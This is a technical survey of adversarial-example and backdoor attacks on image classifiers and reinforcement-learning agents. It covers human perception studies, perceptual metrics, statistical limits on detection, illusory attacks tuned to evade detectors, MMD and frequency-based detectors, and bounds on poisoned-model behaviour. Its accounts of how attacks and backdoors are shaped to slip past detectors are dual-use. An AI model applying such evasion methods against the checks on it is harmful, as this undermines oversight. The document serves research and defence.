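When Liu and colleagues took the sample images away, detection rose, but false alarms rose by twice as much. Viewers without the samples were more suspicious but no better at telling attacked images from clean ones, and the gap between their detection and false-alarm rates was the smallest of all. Liu and colleagues were surprised by the rise in detection and read it as evidence against the common claim that attacks easily escape people who don't know the data, but the rise in false alarms weakens that evidence.

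When poisoned images are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose a reviewer with sample images checks 50,000 training images, of which 500 are poisoned. At the study's average rates, the reviewer would catch about 311 poisoned images and flag about 6,170 clean ones, so only one flagged image in 21 would be poisoned. At the median pace of 66 seconds per 20 images, the check would take about 46 hours. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the type of image. Viewers flagged no more than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs in any condition, but without samples they flagged 48.8% of clean images in a collection of digits on busy coloured backgrounds.

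Detection also depended on the kind of attack. Viewers with sample images flagged 49.4% of images with faint noise meant to fool an unmodified network, and 89.0% of images with a patch as a backdoor trigger. Noise was easiest to see on plain backgrounds such as a blue sky. Even the clean-label poisoning attacks were easy to detect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels across the whole image is too large to go unnoticed.

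These rates probably overstate how often people would notice the changes in ordinary use. The researchers were imitating a security audit, so they told viewers to look for tampering, whereas a driver or a paid labeller would be concentrating on another task. They also enlarged the smallest images to four times their original size, which may have made the noise easier to see. The students were, however, motivated enough to give usable answers. In an earlier trial, paid online workers answered almost at random, and about half of them called identical pairs different.

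The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the detection rate, to show how well a norm would have predicted the results. LPIPS, a learned measure of similarity, and SSIM are both explained below.

| Measure | All attacks, original shown | All attacks, samples shown | All attacks, nothing shown | Noise attacks, samples shown | Noise attacks, nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
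| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SSIM (sign reversed) | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

All four measures predict detection fairly well when viewers can see the original, but noticeably worse when they can't. This makes sense, because the measures all calculate distance from the original.

Most of the noise attacks used the full L∞ budget of 8 levels, so their L∞ sizes were practically identical and couldn't predict differences in visibility. The near-zero figures for L∞ therefore don't show that viewers would miss a budget of 32 as easily as one of 8. They do show that two attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ a lot in visibility, so a reader can't judge from the budget alone how visible a particular attack is.

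### Looking like the original, or just looking normal

One backdoor in the Kansas study used as its trigger an Instagram filter that recoloured the entire image. Viewers spotted it 98.6% of the time when they saw the originals alongside, but flagged only 33% to 39% of the images when they didn't. The filter made the largest average L2 change of all 23 settings, about twice that of a square patch that viewers caught 99% of the time.

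If an inspector doesn't have the original image, an attacked image can pass the check without looking like the original. The perturbation therefore doesn't need a small norm to be stealthy, and an attacker who insists on one gives up options that may work better.

An image that closely resembles the original can still arouse suspicion. Viewers without samples flagged nearly a quarter of the clean images, which hadn't been altered. A reviewer may also check the label, and can notice that a stop sign is labelled "speed limit" without finding the trigger.

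The premise therefore needs to be narrowed to say that an image that looks like its original will usually pass if the original would have passed and nothing else about the image is wrong. That is reasonable, but the attacker still has the harder problem of showing that the image looks like the original.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) built a test for attacks that don't limit the perturbation's norm but aim to produce images that look normal. They define an attack as imperceptible if people's average rating of how modified its images look is within 0.2 points of their average rating for real images from the same source. They use the same source because many ImageNet photographs are old, blurred or badly lit, and an attack shouldn't fail for reproducing those faults. They screened participants for colour blindness, since several of the attacks change colours, and worded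 the task to avoid priming people to expect attacks.

All six attacks failed the test with 346 participants. Three of them recolour images, and the other three use diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators. This is compatible with the Instagram result because the two studies measured different things. Most viewers in Kansas let a filtered image pass, but they flagged filtered images more often than clean ones, and a large enough experiment will detect such a difference. An attacker who needs to get one image past one reviewer may accept those odds, but an attacker who needs thousands to pass should expect a careful audit to find a pattern.

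### Newer studies, smaller budgets

Several recent attack papers include their own tests with viewers. The tests are small and their designs differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning to imitate the people in them. Twenty-six volunteers saw each altered photograph beside its original and tried to identify the altered one, with the option of answering that the two were the same. At a noise budget of 4/255, they couldn't tell the two photographs apart. This is strong evidence that the noise from this attack was invisible in those photographs, because a side-by-side comparison gives viewers the best chance of spotting a difference.

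Larger budgets give mixed results. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about pictures. Viewers sorted 25 attacked and 25 clean images, knowing that some had been altered. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. Both rates are well below those for noise in the Kansas study. The two studies used different attacks and pictures, and noise is harder to see in detailed photographs than in tiny images or on plain backgrounds.

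The same paper compares four attacks at a budget of 16 levels. Ten participants saw ten images from each attack and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. All the images were attacks, although the researchers had told participants that exactly half were. The figures therefore rank the attacks but don't show how often people would notice them. They do confirm that attacks with the same budget can look very different.

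Patches don't have to be conspicuous. *IAP* (2025) presents a method that places and adjusts patches to make them hard to see. Twenty-eight people, all with a machine-learning background, identified the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack. The low figure is impressive because they saw the clean image next to the attacked one. This result also limits what we can conclude from the Kansas study, where patches did poorly, since that study tested older designs.

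Opinion about the usual budget has also shifted. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) shows participants in its detection task an image at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image and one at 1/255 as an example of a hard case.

### Changes that sway people without changing their answer

Even a change that viewers dismiss as noise may affect their judgement. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that people who saw images only briefly made more mistakes on adversarial ones. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, so that it kept its size but no longer matched the picture. The unflipped perturbation caused more errors, so added noise alone didn't explain the effect. Borji objected that the effects were small and that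 the changes were visible, which makes their influence on people less surprising.

Studies also disagree about whether people can guess a network's wrong answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) found that 87% of its participants could do so more often than chance, even when the attack altered only 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's guesses agreed only weakly with the network's answers, and that the agreement depended heavily on which images and answer options the participants saw. It dropped to nearly chance once the experimenters controlled for such details.

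In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) met several of these objections by using much smaller changes and giving people unlimited time. In their most careful experiment, 389 participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph. The researchers had altered one version to push a group of networks towards the label "cat", for example, and the other to push them towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat, or in other rounds more like a truck, even if the photograph showed an omelette.

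With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, participants chose the same version as the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted image can't explain the effect, because the same pair of images appeared with different questions. A network that wasn't used to compute the changes chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time.

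This is some evidence that a change of 2 levels registers with people, but little evidence that they would catch an attack. Participants had to choose between two images, and nobody asked them whether either had been tampered with. Other participants, who only had to name what a single image showed, made few mistakes even at 16 levels. The researchers worry that a bias too weak to matter for one person could add up across a large population, but they didn't test any practical consequence.

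### Distances meant to match perception

If pixel norms are a poor guide, an obvious remedy is to limit some other distance. Attack papers often use one of three alternatives.

**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the matching window y in the altered image, it multiplies three factors:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] × [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

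Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ is its standard deviation, which measures contrast, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

The SSIM formula takes into account the texture of the image being changed, which norms ignore. Suppose an attacker moves half the values in a window up by 8/255 and the other half down by 8/255, at random. With the usual constants, a flat window, such as clear sky, then scores about 0.48, while a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.99. Both changes are the same size under every norm. The difference in SSIM scores is consistent with the Kansas study, where viewers found noise much easier to see on plain backgrounds. SSIM still fails on the shifted stripes, which score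 close to −1 because light and dark have swapped places everywhere.

**LPIPS**, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, uses a neural network's features. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, describe the calculation. Both images go through a network that somebody has already trained to classify photographs. At several layers, LPIPS takes the activations at each position, multiplies them by a set of weights and computes the squared distance between the two images' results. It averages these distances over all positions in a layer and adds up the layers:

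LPIPS(x, x′) = Σⱼ (average over positions of ‖wⱼ ⊙ (oⱼ(x) − oⱼ(x′))‖²)

In this formula, oⱼ is the activations at layer j, wⱼ is the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The designers tuned the weights until the distances predicted human judgements well. In each judgement, a person looked at a reference image and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference.

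**Colour distance** addresses a narrower problem, which is that equal steps in red, green and blue aren't equally visible. It converts each pixel to a lightness value, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow, on scales where equal distances are meant to look about equally different. It then measures how far each pixel's colour has moved, often with corrections for colours where the scales are uneven, and combines the results over the image. This allows an attacker larger changes in colours where the eye is less sensitive. But it still works pixel by pixel, so it doesn't account for whether a change is concentrated around a cat's eyes or scattered over the fur. Fazlija and colleagues consider limits based on perceptual measures more promising than pixel norms, but they also cite evidence that the standard perceptual measures don't necessarily match what people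 see.

Learned measures can also be attacked themselves. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started with 12,227 cases in which every human judge had agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. For each measure, they kept the cases where its answer matched the judges'. They then altered the closer image by at most about 4 levels out of 255 and counted how often the measure's answer flipped. In a separate test, they changed only one pixel.

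| Measure | Agreed with the judges before the attack | Flipped by a faint change | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched people's judgements far more often than L2 did, but it was also far easier to fool. DISTS, another learned measure, was about as accurate as LPIPS and much harder to fool with faint changes, so a measure can be this accurate without being as fragile as LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu inspected the changes themselves and judged them imperceptible, but given this field's history, a panel of viewers would have been better.

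Ghazanfari and colleagues found the same weakness with a different method. They searched for changes of at most 0.05 per value that would raise LPIPS as much as possible. Nearly every image they tried scored above 0.5, a level at which earlier work had found differences visible, although the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. A version of LPIPS with weights retrained on adversarial examples gave these images low scores, but it was still not immune to attacks aimed at it directly.

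In most of these demonstrations, the measure gives a large distance for a change that people can't see. The opposite error, a small distance for a change that people do see, is probably possible too, and it would support a false claim of stealth. When Ghazanfari and colleagues let an attacker alter either of the two candidate images, the agreement of LPIPS with human choices fell by up to 15 points, and one way for such an attacker to reduce agreement is to make the worse image score as closer. The risk is greatest when an attack uses the measure as its own limit, because the search for a successful image will then favour visible changes that the measure underrates. A low LPIPS score is therefore weaker evidence of stealth when the attack was designed to keep that score low.

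## Statistical traces that a small change can leave

An altered image that looks normal to people can still fail an automatic check, such as one that measures how often its pixel values are odd numbers or how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. Nobody can try every such check, but probability theory gives limits on what any of them could detect.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose an inspector receives an observation, which may be one image, a batch of images or a whole video. It is a random draw from the clean distribution P if nobody has interfered, or from the attacked distribution Q if an attacker has. The inspector's task of deciding which distribution produced it is called a hypothesis test.

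Every test is defined by the set A of observations that trigger an alarm. The probability of a false alarm, meaning an alarm on clean data, is α = P(A). The probability of a miss, meaning no alarm on attacked data, is β = 1 − Q(A). A test that always raises an alarm misses no attacks, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

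TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

A test's detection rate, 1 − β, can exceed its false alarm rate, α, by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of the data it sees with and without an attack, so α + β ≥ 1 − TV. If TV is 0.1, a test with 3% false alarms catches at most 13% of attacks. This limit holds for any test, whether a person or a neural network performs it.

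The best test reaches the limit by raising the alarm on exactly those observations that are more likely under Q than under P. Building it requires knowing both distributions, and inspectors rarely know the attacker's. They may therefore miss an attack even when the TV is large, although a small TV does guarantee that an attack is hard to detect.

KL divergence also compares the two distributions, this time by averaging a logarithm:

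D(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm has base 2. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and infinite if some clean observation could never occur under attack. It isn't a true distance, because exchanging P and Q generally changes the result. It limits every test through the inequality

α ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ D(P‖Q)

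With a divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, a test with 3% false alarms catches at most about 8% of attacks.

The total KL divergence for n independent observations is n times the divergence for one. After 100 observations at 0.02 nats each, the total is 2 nats, and the cap on detection rises from 8% to about 89%. For a fixed false alarm rate, the best test's miss rate eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−nD), where D is the divergence for one observation (Stein's lemma). An attacker who strikes n times and wants to keep the total fixed must therefore limit the divergence to 1/n of that total each time, a restriction that doesn't apply to someone who needs to fool a system only once.

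### Equal sizes, opposite traces

If an attacker lowers every odd pixel value in a 32 by 32 colour photograph by one, no value changes by more than 1/255. This is an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget and far too little to see, but it makes all 3,072 values even. If values in clean photographs were independent and equally likely to be odd or even, the chance of a clean photograph having only even values would be 1 in 2 to the power 3,072. A program that checks for odd values would then catch every altered photograph with practically no false alarms. The TV between clean and altered photographs is almost 1, and the KL divergence is infinite because altered photographs never contain an odd value.

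Coin flips are only a rough model of real images, but an ordinary photograph is still very unlikely to have no odd pixel values. A completely black picture has none, so this check would flag it too.

Suppose the attacker sets the lowest bit of every value, which determines whether the value is odd or even, by a fresh coin flip, with the same 1/255 limit on the change. Under the coin-flip model, the altered photographs have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, so no test can do better than guessing.

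A large change can be just as hard to detect. If an attacker replaces the photograph with another drawn at random from the same source, most pixel values will change a lot. But the replacement has the same distribution as clean photographs, so TV and KL divergence are both zero.

| Change to the photograph | Largest change to any value | Statistical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Make every value even | 1/255 | One image is enough |
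| Redraw the lowest bits at random | 1/255 | None, under the coin-flip model |
| Swap in another photograph from the same source | Up to the full range | None |
| Paint the photograph white | Up to the full range | One image is enough |

So a perturbation budget does not determine whether a change can be detected. Swapping in another photograph fools only an inspector who sees it on its own, since anyone who has the original or the previous video frame will notice at once. The attacker must also pick the replacement at random. If every replacement were a speed-limit sign, an inspector could detect the attack by counting the signs. The swap may not cause a classification error, because the network can label the new photograph correctly even though that label is wrong for the actual road.

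### An idea from hidden messages

This way of defining stealth comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous. Christian Cachin proposed it at a workshop in 1998 and set it out more fully in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000). Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other and will move them to a stricter prison if she suspects a hidden message. Cachin treats her decision as a hypothesis test between ordinary messages, C, and messages with something hidden inside, S. Alice's method is secure up to a level κ if

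D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ κ

If κ is zero, the method is perfectly secure. If the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, she misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−κ), where κ is measured in bits.

The random lowest bits above work like Cachin's simplest perfectly secure method. Alice encrypts her message so that it looks like random bits, which leaves no trace if her ordinary messages are random bits too. But as Cachin remarks, no warden would let prisoners exchange such messages. The guarantee also depends on how accurately clean data is modelled. If a camera leaves faint patterns in the lowest bits of its photographs, redrawing those bits erases the patterns, and an inspector who knows about them can notice that they are gone.

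For a series of independent messages, Cachin divides the divergence by the number of messages. A low average doesn't mean the whole series is safe from detection, because evidence accumulates across messages.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, applied the same limit to attacks on agents. An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The attacker falsifies the observations. A norm can keep each falsified observation close to the real one, but a series of small changes may still add up to a movement that physics doesn't allow. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit the divergence between whole sequences of observations and actions. The attacker tries to

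minimise the agent's expected reward, subject to D(normal sequences‖attacked sequences) ≤ κ

They call an attack with κ = 0 a perfect illusory attack.

In their smallest example, the agent sees one of two states, acts once and collects a reward. The rare state comes up with probability 1/3 and the common one with probability 2/3. Left alone, the agent earns 1 on average. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the rare state then seems to come up two-thirds of the time. The divergence is

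D = (1/3) ln((1/3) / (2/3)) + (2/3) ln((2/3) / (1/3)) = (1/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.23 nats

An inspector who sees one round and raises the alarm whenever the rare state appears has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of one third each. If the inspector instead sees 21 rounds and raises the alarm when the rare state appears in most of them, both rates fall to about 5.6%.

The attacker can avoid this by always showing the common state when the rare one comes up, and showing the rare state only half the time when the common one comes up. The agent then sees the rare state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, so the divergence is zero. This weakens the attack, because the agent still earns 1/6 on average. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent gets no separate reward signal while in use. With such a signal, it could notice that its reward had fallen from 1 to 1/6.

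Accepting a little divergence buys a lot of damage:

| Share of common states disguised | Rare state appears | Divergence | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1/3 of the time | 0 | 1/6 |
| Three-quarters | 1/2 of the time | 0.057 nats | 1/12 |
| All | 2/3 of the time | 0.231 nats | 0 |

In every row, the attacker also disguises all the rare states. The middle row halves the agent's remaining reward for a quarter of the divergence of full swapping. (The paper puts the divergence of full swapping at about 0.11, which doesn't match the formula in nats, 0.23, or in bits, 0.33.)

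Franzmeyer and colleagues then tried four standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Pendulum it holds a pendulum upright. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, it makes a simulated body move forward. They trained a detector on undisturbed episodes to recognise normal movement, and set it to raise false alarms in 3% of episodes. The table shows the share of episodes it flagged, with the agent's reward in brackets.

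| Task | No attack | Norm-bounded attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2% (500) | 100% (9) | 3.7% (11) | 3.1% (30) |
| Pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 100% (−1,387) | 3.6% (−980) | 3.0% (−1,205) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% (2,595) | 100% (−1,644) | 0% (−241) | 2.9% (6) |
| Hopper | 2.8% (958) | 95.6% (−762) | 1.6% (−261) | 3.1% (679) |

The norm-bounded and learned illusory attacks had the same L2 budget of 0.2 per step, so the budget can't explain why the detector caught one and missed the other. Even with a budget of 0.05, the detector flagged between 76% and 100% of the norm-bounded attack's episodes. The perfect attack could make much larger changes, but in Hopper it did fairly little harm.

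The learned attacks had low detection rates partly because of how the researchers made them. They adjusted κ in each task to the sensitivity of this detector. During training, they also replaced the divergence with a simpler quantity, the squared distance between the observation shown and the one that the task's physics predicts. The results show that a good detector missed attacks tuned against it, but not that every detector must.

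The HalfCheetah result suggests that an unusually low number of alarms over many episodes could reveal the learned attack. The detector raised no alarms in 1,000 attacked episodes, but would have raised about 31 in 1,000 clean ones.

The researchers also showed short clips of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate-level students, who judged whether each clip showed the same system as an introductory video. The students flagged more than 80% of clips with norm-bounded attacks, 32.4% with illusory attacks and 34.2% with no attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell illusory attacks from normal behaviour, but the study is too small to support this. The published percentages fit 108 judgements for each kind of clip, which would mean nine students rather than ten. Even if these judgements were independent, the results would be compatible with people flagging illusory attacks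 ten percentage points more often than clean clips. The evidence is weaker still because the students flagged a third of the clean clips and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

Newer attacks on agents that see images still aim to avoid detection, but they no longer guarantee it. *CIVA* (2026) uses a version of the illusory attack for comparison, but replaces the divergence with L2 or LPIPS distance from a predicted clean image and keeps the perturbation within an ordinary norm budget. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) doesn't require a small norm and measures stealth by how realistic the false images are and how well they fit the preceding ones. These quantities are easier to calculate than a divergence between long sequences of images, but they don't limit what other tests could detect.

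### Testing a batch of inputs

An inspector who knows neither P nor Q may still have a store of clean inputs and a batch of suspicious ones. A two-sample test checks whether both groups could have come from the same distribution. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a similarity score k, which is high for two inputs that are close together and low for two that are far apart:

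MMD² = average k within the clean group + average k within the suspicious group − 2 × average k between the groups

If the distributions match, these terms cancel out, apart from random variation. To measure that variation, the inspector pools the two groups, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If the inspector raises the alarm only when the original MMD exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, the false alarm rate stays at about 5%.

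In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied this test to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. They counted an attack as confidently detected if the test caught it in all 200 trials. Batches of 10 to 100 attacked inputs were enough for most attacks. On digits, the test needed 50 images to detect an attack that changed every pixel and 100 to detect one that changed about 16 pixels. Even with 500 images, it did not confidently detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel.

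The test can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, and it can't classify a single input. It also responds to any difference in distribution, including harmless ones that a new camera could introduce. When Grosse and colleagues mirrored the digits, the MMD rose to 0.306, higher than the 0.281 for an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.07.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods, including Grosse and colleagues' MMD test. A stronger attack on CIFAR-10 escaped detection even when the batch contained all 10,000 test images. Evidence should have accumulated over so many images, but the MMD on raw pixels hardly responded to the differences that the attack left. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such attacks defeat their approach.

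*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defended the test, and later detectors have adopted its approach of also comparing the features that a trained classifier computes. Such tests are still weaker on small batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that one such test detected adversarial images 91% of the time with batches of 100, 78% with batches of 50 and 59% with batches of 20.

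Zhou and colleagues trace this to the MMD's focus on averages. The features of adversarial images can have nearly the same average as those of clean images but be more spread out. They can also respond differently to a little random noise added to the image. The new test measures both effects. With batches of ten images and a budget of 4/255, it detected nearly every batch, at least 24.8% better than the older tests. It also withstood an attack the researchers designed against it, though the history of the MMD test is a reason to wait until other people have attacked it too. Harmless changes in the data can still trigger it.

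### Traces in the frequencies

A backdoor trigger that is faint in every pixel may still stand out when the image is converted to another form. The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image and high frequencies describe sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Photographs consist mostly of gradual changes, and a wave's contribution typically falls with roughly the square of its frequency.

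In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that many published triggers, including two that their designers had kept small in L2 and L0, leave unusually strong high frequencies in images. A small patch adds high frequencies through its sharp edges, and faint noise adds them by making neighbouring pixels less alike. Blending in a second picture has a similar effect because the two pictures don't line up.

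A detector was trained on the frequencies of clean images and of images altered at random with blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures. Its training data contained no real triggers, but it caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.99% of images with the L2-limited trigger and all those with the L0-limited one. A similar detector that used pixels instead of frequencies caught 56% of the former and none of the latter.

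These rates look less impressive next to the false alarms. Zeng and colleagues report the detector's overall accuracy on sets that were half clean, from which the share of clean images flagged follows directly:

| Detector trained on | Tested on | L2-limited trigger caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 2.3% |
| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 100% | 12.1% |
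| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 99.95% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then adjusted using 100 clean signs | German traffic signs | 99.97% | 17.1% |

In the third row, the detector caught nearly every trigger but also flagged most of the clean signs, so it was largely reacting to the new kind of image. A modest number of clean examples fixed much of this problem.

An attacker who knows about the frequency check can avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues made a smooth trigger with an attack success rate of 97.25%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.50% to 84.54%. After they retrained the detector on this trigger, it distinguished clean from triggered images with 82.49% accuracy and cut the attack success rate to 19.72%. It also detected 89.37% of images with other smoothed triggers that were not in its training data.

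*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) aims to hide a trigger in both pixels and frequencies, and it penalises the L2 distance between the clean and altered frequencies. As the paper notes, this distance is the same when measured in pixels. The cosine transform only rotates the list of numbers, which doesn't change its length. The penalty therefore limits the total change but not which frequencies it affects, so any extra stealth has to come from the choice of frequencies.

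Passing the frequency check doesn't show that a backdoor is stealthy either. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which also measures traces in activations and weights, concludes that no single measurement is enough to support that claim.

### Why no detector catches everything

Attacks that succeed often must leave some statistical trace, at least if they keep the correct labels unchanged. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, prove a version of this for classifiers with two classes. A classifier's being wrong about an image is an event like any other, so its probability can't differ between clean and attacked images by more than the total variation distance:

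error rate on attacked images ≤ error rate on clean images + TV(P, Q)

(Zhang and colleagues state the bound with twice the TV, but the argument works without the factor of two.) If an attack raises the error rate from 5% to 95%, TV is at least 0.9, and some test could catch most of the attacked images with few false alarms. The result doesn't cover swapped photographs, whose correct label may change. It is also of little use against an attacker who alters one input in a thousand, because almost all the inputs the inspector sees are then clean.

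Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker who evades a detector of this kind must do less damage. That would follow if the detector measured total variation distance (TV). But TV is very hard to estimate from a limited number of images, so they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be small when TV is large. The proof also relies on a test that raises the alarm when the classifier is wrong, and an inspector could run that test only by already knowing the right answer.

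Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how close the two problems are. Suppose a detector can either label an image or reject it. It is robust on an image x up to a budget ε if it labels x correctly and never gives a wrong label to any image within ε of x, though it may reject such images. From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never rejects anything:

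1. The classifier receives an image x′ within ε/2 of x and passes it to the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within the search radius. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image whenever another image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Both constructions require an impractically large search, but neither needs extra training data.

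Readers can therefore check a claim about a detector by comparing it with the best classifier at half the budget. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to be 75% robust up to an L2 budget of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known at the time reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, which doesn't show how they would perform against an attacker who adapts. The figures agreed when both the detector and the classifier had mathematical proofs of robustness. One such detector had 37% certified robust accuracy at 8/255, and the comparable classifier had 39% at 4/255.

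The argument doesn't prove the 12 claims false, since a very slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr sees no sign of this, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. The theorem also needs a true distance between images, so it doesn't apply to patches measured by their area. It concerns a detector that must handle every permitted change to a single image. A test on a batch of images can be useful without meeting that standard if attacks are frequent enough.

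Total variation distance doesn't account for computing time. A test that detects a change may exist but take too long to run in practice, and some backdoors are designed to exploit this to hide in a model's weights.

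## Limiting how far a poisoned model's behaviour may change

When an attacker poisons the model and leaves the target input untouched, a perturbation budget has nothing to measure, and only the behavioural bound applies. With f for the original network, f* for the poisoned one and R for the reference set of non-target inputs, Pang and colleagues write it as

average over x in R of |f*(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ

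The vertical bars in the formula can be read in more than one way. If f(x) is a list of class probabilities, they can mean the total change in those probabilities. If f(x) is a single class such as "cat", subtraction isn't possible, and the bars most naturally equal 1 when the two models' answers differ and 0 when they match. Pang and colleagues count differing answers in their experiments, which makes δ a limit on the disagreement rate, but they label the results "average accuracy drop", which is a different quantity.

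For attacks that changed only the model, the reported figures range from 0.11% on CIFAR-10 to 3.83% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 reference set had 9,000 images, so 0.11% is about ten images. If the figure is a disagreement rate, the attack changed about ten answers, but if it is an accuracy drop, the attack may have changed hundreds, because the drop is the number of correct answers lost minus the number gained.

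### Four versions of the bound

| Measure | What the tester needs | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Correct labels and the original's score | New errors offset by new correct answers |
| Disagreement rate | The original's answers, but no labels | Changes in confidence that don't change the answer |
| Average change in class probabilities | The original's probabilities | Large changes on a few inputs |
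| Largest change on any reference input | The original's output on every input | Many changes just under the limit |

Suppose a poisoned network gets 300 images wrong that the original got right, out of 10,000, and gets another 300 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy hasn't moved at all, but it disagrees with the original on at least 6% of the images. In general, if a is the share of answers that go from right to wrong, b the share that go from wrong to right, and c the share that go from one wrong answer to another, then

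accuracy drop = a − b

disagreement rate = a + b + c

The accuracy drop can therefore never exceed the disagreement rate, but it can be far smaller. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues point out in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) that two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Two networks with 94.7% accuracy can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10.6% of inputs, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

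A network's answer can also change when its probabilities barely move, or stay the same when they move a lot. If a network gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, a tiny shift can change its answer, but a drop from 0.96 to 0.55 for "cat" does not. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two networks can give different answers only if their probabilities differ, in total, by at least the gap between the top two classes in the less decided network. A limit on how far probabilities may change therefore protects an answer better when the network is confident in it.

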